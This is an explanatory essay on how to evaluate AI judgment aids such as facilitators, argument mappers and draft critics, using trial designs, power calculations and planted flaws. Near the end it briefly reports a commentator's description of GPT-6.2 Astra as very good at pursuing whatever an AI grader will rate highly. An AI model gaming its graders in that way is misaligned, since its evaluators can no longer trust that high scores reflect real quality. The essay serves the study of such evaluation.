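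Suppose a minister's aide, who would rather not call up the reserves, asks a model to show that the neighbour is only holding an exercise. If the model puts the chance of attack at 2%, when it would have answered 10% to a neutral question, the wording has moved the estimate from above the minister's 5% threshold to below it. The aide may not realise this.

Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, favourable and unfavourable terms and checking whether the answer changes. This takes little effort, but unlike most structured techniques it works only on a machine, because a human analyst would remember the first question. Neither study tested whether ACH or an assumptions check would make a model more stable, though this is an obvious thing to test.

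### Getting people to share what they know

Models can also help groups think, by playing devil's advocate, sitting on a Delphi panel or running the discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested models running the discussion, in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes in an online chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each advantage added a point to a city's score and each drawback subtracted one. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but because this was a hidden-profile task, each member saw a selection of facts that made the runner-up look best.

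Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share information, and some had an extra person as facilitator. In the rest, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds. It was given none of the facts, and its job was to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

GPT-4o did get people to share more facts. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. It often called on quiet members by name, which the human facilitators did much less.

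Groups did not make better choices with GPT-4o's help. The best city was the choice of 23% of the groups with GPT-4o and 31% of the groups with no help, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so they rule out a large benefit. People were also no happier with the task or their group. They thought GPT-4o was better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting.

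If the groups had simply added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 60% of those without help and 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city. Most groups had mentioned enough facts to make the right choice but didn't use them. Points about the runner-up, which everybody liked at the start, had nearly twice as much influence on the choice as points about the best city. Getting a few more facts into the chat is therefore a smaller problem for a facilitator than helping the group use the facts it already has.

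In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), 81 teams of German students did a version of the airline-pilot task. Some teams worked with Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. For some of these teams, Alex had all the information about the candidates. For the others, it replaced one team member and had only that member's share. The students did not know how much information it had.

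| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of facts known to only one member that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's advice | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |

An AI with only some of the facts again led people to share more information without choosing better. The fully informed AI more than doubled the rate of correct choices, largely by recommending the right candidate. This helps if an organisation can give one system everything its staff know, but the organisation could then also give its staff the full list of facts. In the original version of the task, most students who saw every fact picked the right pilot without any AI.

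Alsobay and colleagues kept GPT-4o from recommending a city so that the group would make the decision itself. Their calculation suggests a compromise in which the facilitator could add up the points the group has mentioned and ask why the group's favourite isn't ahead. This would target the step where the groups went wrong, without telling them what to choose.

### Arguments as maps

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name, meant to help one person reason about a set of documents. A language model extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and objections, and the user arranges them in a diagram. The model can propose additions, but they enter the diagram only if the user accepts them. To compare claims, the software builds a matrix like the one in ACH, with the evidence that best distinguishes between the claims at the top.

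In one of the researchers' examples, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix shows that most of the evidence, such as America's reliance on China, fits both answers. The analyst therefore stops counting it and lists developments that would settle the question. This part of ACH worked best in the British trial, where it made analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful.

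Nobody has yet shown that GroundWork has this effect on real users. Vink and colleagues assessed it with three scenarios they worked through themselves and with hour-long demonstrations to four people: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. All four recognised their own work in it. But the researchers say the study can't show whether people do better with the tool than without it.

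The four raised two problems that a larger trial should examine. The lawyer pointed out that one Supreme Court decision outweighs any number of lower-court rulings, so a diagram that shows what supports a claim doesn't show how strong the support is. Counting minuses in ACH has the same flaw. The data analyst was uneasy about letting software sort documents, because sorting them was "my way of learning to understand" them. A user who skips that work may get a better diagram but understand the subject less well.

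### Does fluent analysis carry too much weight?

In June 2026 the CIA's journal published a warning about this kind of help, though it included no measurements. AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Models can also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which a busy analyst may accept without much thought. The proposed remedies include labelling what the AI contributed, using several models, and reserving devil's advocacy and structured techniques for people.

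Some research makes this credible. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) compares how people and models make sense of a set of documents. It describes the models as prone to "aggressive hypothesis generation" and reports that people often captured the facts better. Kimi K2.5's results in finance look similar. The techniques made its hypotheses more insightful but less well supported, and the judge liked them more. But the judge was a language model, so its preference isn't evidence about how analysts would react.

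The German students, by contrast, are the best evidence that people don't accept everything an AI tells them. They followed the chatbot much less often when it had only some of the information, although it was presented as a member of the team and nobody had told them about this limit. They also trusted it less and questioned it more.

But their caution did not help them. Most of the teams that doubted the partly informed chatbot fell back on a candidate they had liked from the start, and also made poor use of the accurate facts it had given them. The students could at least compare its statements with what they had just memorised, whereas an analyst who asks a model to summarise 500 reports hasn't read most of them and has little to judge the summary by except how convincing it sounds.

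## How to test an AI judgment aid

Suppose a company offers a defence ministry an assistant that criticises draft assessments. An official pastes in a draft and the reports behind it, and the assistant points out assumptions, suggests other explanations and lists evidence that the draft ignores. The company claims that officials will catch more serious flaws before a draft reaches the minister, not that forecasts will improve. Officials who have tried the assistant like it, but that is weak evidence for the company's claim. In the experiment with GPT-3.5 as devil's advocate, the groups that made the best decisions had the lowest opinion of their own teamwork.

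The ministry should write down what would count as success before it collects any data. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and the assistant has no effect, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference.

### Four groups, and drafts that were already right

In the trial, each official gets four drafts, along with the reports they are based on, and revises each one or leaves it unchanged. The ministry randomly assigns the officials to four groups.

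| Group | Time per draft | What a comparison with the assistant shows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 minutes | Whether the assistant and the extra time help at all |
| No help, extra time | 60 minutes | Whether the gain comes only from a longer look |
| One-page checklist | 60 minutes | Whether a sheet of paper works as well |
| Assistant | 60 minutes | – |

The test should mainly compare the assistant with the paper checklist, because a ministry that can get the same result with the checklist alone has no reason to buy software.

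The checklist has to be good, or the assistant will look better than it is by comparison. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) show how to make one in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*. To develop criteria for security analysts' reports on possible cyberattacks, they took items from 13 published guidelines and then interviewed 15 practitioners about what they look for. The final criteria include whether the main conclusion is clear, whether the proposed actions are concrete and in order of priority, and whether the report states its assumptions. The ministry could do the same with its own senior readers. But the graders shouldn't use the same list, because officials in the checklist group could then score well just by repeating its wording.

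Half the drafts should contain a planted flaw that makes the main judgment wrong, such as counting one source's reports twice. In the other half, the main judgment should be right. The designers should decide whether each judgment is right from the evidence in the file, not from what happened later.

If the trial included only flawed drafts, an assistant that objected to everything would look excellent. False alarms matter as much as hits, as with the objections of Israel's devil's advocate unit. Suppose that officials without help correct 50% of flawed drafts and wrongly change 10% of sound ones, and that with the assistant they correct 70% but wrongly change 30%. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the extra corrections would equal the extra wrong changes. But if only 20 of every 100 drafts in the ministry's normal work are flawed, the assistant leads officials to correct 4 more flawed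 drafts and wrongly change 16 more sound ones. It is then worth having only if correcting a flawed draft does more than four times as much good as wrongly changing a sound one does harm.

Needless doubt can do harm even when the official keeps the judgment but states it less confidently. An official who changes "very likely" to "possible" because the assistant listed five far-fetched alternatives has made a sound draft less useful to the minister. Raters should take off marks for this.

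The trial can also measure whether officials ask better questions. The designers could list ten further reports and work out how much each could change the minister's decision, then let each official request two. In the example of the neighbour's troops, an official would score well for asking about blood supplies at the border hospitals, but would get no points for asking for another account of the announced exercise.

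Three raters should mark each final version out of ten without knowing which group produced it. The official American standards for analysis could supply some of the criteria, but the raters also need a key for each draft that lists its planted flaw or confirms that it has none. An editor should remove any of the assistant's formatting or stock phrases. The raters should also guess which group each version came from. With four equal groups, they would be right about 25% of the time by chance, so a much higher figure would mean the blinding had failed.

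### How many officials the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a threshold that produces a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 25 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group, or 700 for all four groups. An effect of that size is still worth having, because if scores follow a bell curve, it would put the average official with the assistant ahead of 62% of those with the checklist.

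Most null results from small trials are therefore weak evidence. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial with 25 people per group has only about an 18% chance of detecting it. Even if the two groups' averages were equal, the data would be compatible with anything from a harm of 0.55 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.55. The British trial of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) was this size. With 175 people per group, the range would be about 0.2 in either direction, and a null result would be a good reason not to buy the assistant.

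Small trials also mislead when they find a benefit. With 25 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, every trial that finds a significant benefit will overstate it, usually by about a factor of two or more.

Having each official revise four drafts reduces the number of officials needed, though not to a quarter, because people who do well on one draft tend to do well on the next. If the correlation between an official's marks is 0.3, the average of four marks has about half the variance of a single mark, so the trial needs about 83 officials per group instead of 175. But if everyone gets the same four drafts, the result may depend on those drafts. It would be better to prepare 20 and give each official two flawed and two sound ones, chosen at random.

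### Advice that was wrong on purpose

The closest working example comes from social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who report an illegal post must explain why they think it is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI help with these reports on 450 people in Germany. Each person looked through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to report the illegal ones, name the law each one broke and give reasons.

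A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw a conventional explanation, in which the AI picked one law and gave a brief reason. The rest used what the researchers call an evaluative aid, which gave arguments for and against several laws and recommended none. In both AI groups, the researchers made the AI's analysis correct for one of the illegal posts and wrong for the other.

| | Conventional explanation | Evaluative aid |
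|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Typical time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The evaluative aid clearly protected people from the AI's mistakes. The small loss when the AI was right could be due to chance. If it is real, the evaluative aid is the better design only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time, because it raises accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 4.7 when the AI is right. In the trial, the AI was wrong half the time, so a developer who quoted only the overall accuracy would exaggerate the benefit for an AI that is usually right.

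Sekwenz and colleagues also tested whether people using the two aids were equally accurate, to within 5 percentage points, when the AI was right. They could not confirm this, but 150 people per group were too few to do so. Even if the two groups had scored exactly the same, the uncertainty would have been nearly 7 points either way. The trial would have needed roughly 900 people per group to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good aids were within 5 points of each other. Showing that an assistant does no harm can therefore take a much bigger trial than showing that it helps.

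Two trained coders independently rated people's written reasons from 1 to 5 on qualities such as depth and coverage of the elements of the offence. Neither kind of AI help made a detectable difference to these ratings, even though people's answers improved. The British trial of ACH found the reverse, with analysts using evidence better but not giving better answers, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the reporting form may have helped all three groups to reason, because even the unaided group had to mark the legal elements of each offence, which in effect gave them a checklist.

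The ministry should copy the study's use of planted errors but not the rest of its design. The main tests of accuracy compared the two aids with each other rather than with unaided people, and no group had extra time. The researchers also excluded people who had technical problems and people who had reported harmless posts. Excluding the latter removed some of the false alarms that are most important to count when testing a critical assistant.

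### When flawed reports win

A well-designed trial can still give the wrong answer if the scoring rewards good writing. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on long research reports of the kind AI systems produce by searching the web. For each of ten questions, they prepared a sound report and a version that read just as smoothly but had deliberate flaws, such as circular arguments and unsupported claims. They scored both with RACE, an existing metric in which a language model writes the criteria and then grades the report.

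The flawed reports' RACE scores were only about 9% lower on average, and several scored higher than the sound versions. Scores on the researchers' own metric, in which an AI agent looks up evidence to check the reasoning, fell by about 40%. The metrics use different scales, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, and the team that designed the new metric also designed the flaws. But a difference in scale can't explain why some flawed reports scored above sound ones on RACE.

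RACE was no better at detecting outdated information. On 20 questions about fast-changing subjects, it gave up-to-date reports a comprehensiveness score of 50.02 and gave reports that left out the latest eleven months of information 50.04.

Checking citations also failed to detect false claims. Ben Avraham and colleagues paired true claims with plausible false ones, each with a source that supported it. An existing citation check gave the same score no matter how many claims were false, because it tested only whether the source supported the claim. An intelligence report that accurately quoted Curveball's false claims would pass the same check.

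HypoArena's AI judge may have had a similar weakness, since it sometimes preferred answers whose hypotheses it had separately marked as less well supported. The ministry should test its human raters for this weakness before the trial. It could give each rater 20 pairs of equally polished assessments, with one sound and one flawed assessment in each pair, and ask which is better. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Raters who score below 15 shouldn't grade the trial, and the same rule should apply to any AI that helps them.

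### What agreement between experts is worth

Even good raters sometimes disagree about which of two assessments is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced this problem when they tested how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

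When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, a researcher from the other pair initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement reached 68% for judgments that researchers made after discussion and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

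The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Luck could explain that score, since the luckiest of 19 people tossing a coin for each pair would typically get about 60% right. Luck is a less likely explanation for Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, or for its score of 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. On the other pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to.

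Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, bad luck is an unlikely explanation only for scores below about 40%. If the result holds up, the model consistently chooses what the researchers dislike, and reversing its choices would give a better score. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 4.6 had also filtered the proposals, leaving only ones that an AI grader would rate highly. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which would fit this explanation but doesn't establish it.

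It is also unclear how much weight the researchers' preferences deserve. Before the discussions, they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this kind of set-up lets anyone give a considered opinion.

In 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes, so agreement afterwards is better evidence of the proposal's quality. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would work. But 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. On those proposals, a model that matches the label has learned what one group of researchers values, and a different group could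 reasonably disagree.

Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest preferences, which made the labels more reliable but removed most of the close calls, where people most want advice. The ministry should keep some drafts that its experts disagree about and score those drafts separately. On these, the assistant should gain marks for giving the best case for each side and lose marks for pushing officials towards one.

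Where results are available, they are a better standard than agreement with experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight problems in AI research while a separate AI program carried them out. It measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, although the data were compatible with anything from 1.15 to 4.37 times. This is consistent with the poor results on research proposals, because choosing the next experiment is a different skill from choosing which problem to study. But it shows that a low score for agreeing with experts is a poor reason to conclude that models lack research judgment in general.

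### Recchia's case for more datasets

Developers could use the ministry's test drafts for training as well as testing. In a prize-winning essay for the 2024 competition on automating wisdom, Gabriel Recchia proposed building datasets of the skills that good judgment depends on. These skills include finding errors, breaking a task into parts, noticing when small errors accumulate and spotting misleading statements. Developers could train models on these datasets or put examples from them in a prompt. With datasets from several fields, they could also test whether a skill carries over between fields. The work requires little money and no access to unreleased models.

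One of the competition's judges liked the idea's simplicity but thought nearly everything would depend on what went into the datasets. The judge also noted that Recchia had not analysed whether more data would make models wiser.

Recchia's proposal is strongest for skills with checkable answers. If designers plant an error in a draft, they can tell whether the model finds it. They can also test whether the model notices how small errors accumulate, as happened in the Iraq estimate, because they can calculate how uncertain the final judgment should be. Experts' preferences are much harder to turn into useful data. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals to produce 92 usable pairs. When Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' judgments in the prompt, some models improved and others didn't. Many models just learned which techniques particular researchers liked.

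A dataset of expert judgment should therefore record the experts' reasons and confidence, and whether they disagreed about facts or values, so that a developer can train a model on the reasons as well as the verdicts. The ministry must also keep the drafts for its own trial away from the company. Otherwise the assistant may do well because it was trained on them.

### Taking the assistant away

The trial described so far shows what officials can do while using the assistant, but not whether they are learning from it or losing the habit of checking drafts themselves. The data analyst who tried GroundWork had a similar worry.

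To find out, the ministry could let the officials use their assigned method at work for three months, then take away the assistant and the checklist. A month later, everyone would revise four new drafts, including some on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose the assistant group had beaten the checklist group by 0.5 standard deviations while using the assistant. If the assistant group is still ahead by 0.3, its officials have probably learned something they can use on their own. If it is now behind by 0.3, they have come to depend on the assistant.

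If officials stop using the assistant, the ministry should still count their results in the group they started in. Those who found the assistant useless are the most likely to give up, so leaving them out would make it look better than it is. The ministry should also recruit extra people at the start. If a fifth of them leave the ministry before the final test, it needs 104 per group to finish with 83.

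A ministry needs officials who can tell when the assistant is wrong, even if it plans to keep the assistant and doesn't mind them doing worse without it. It can test this by planting a few bad criticisms of sound drafts in the assistant's feedback at the beginning and again after three months. If officials accept 20% of them the first time and 40% the second, they have become worse at catching the assistant's mistakes, even if their average marks have gone up.
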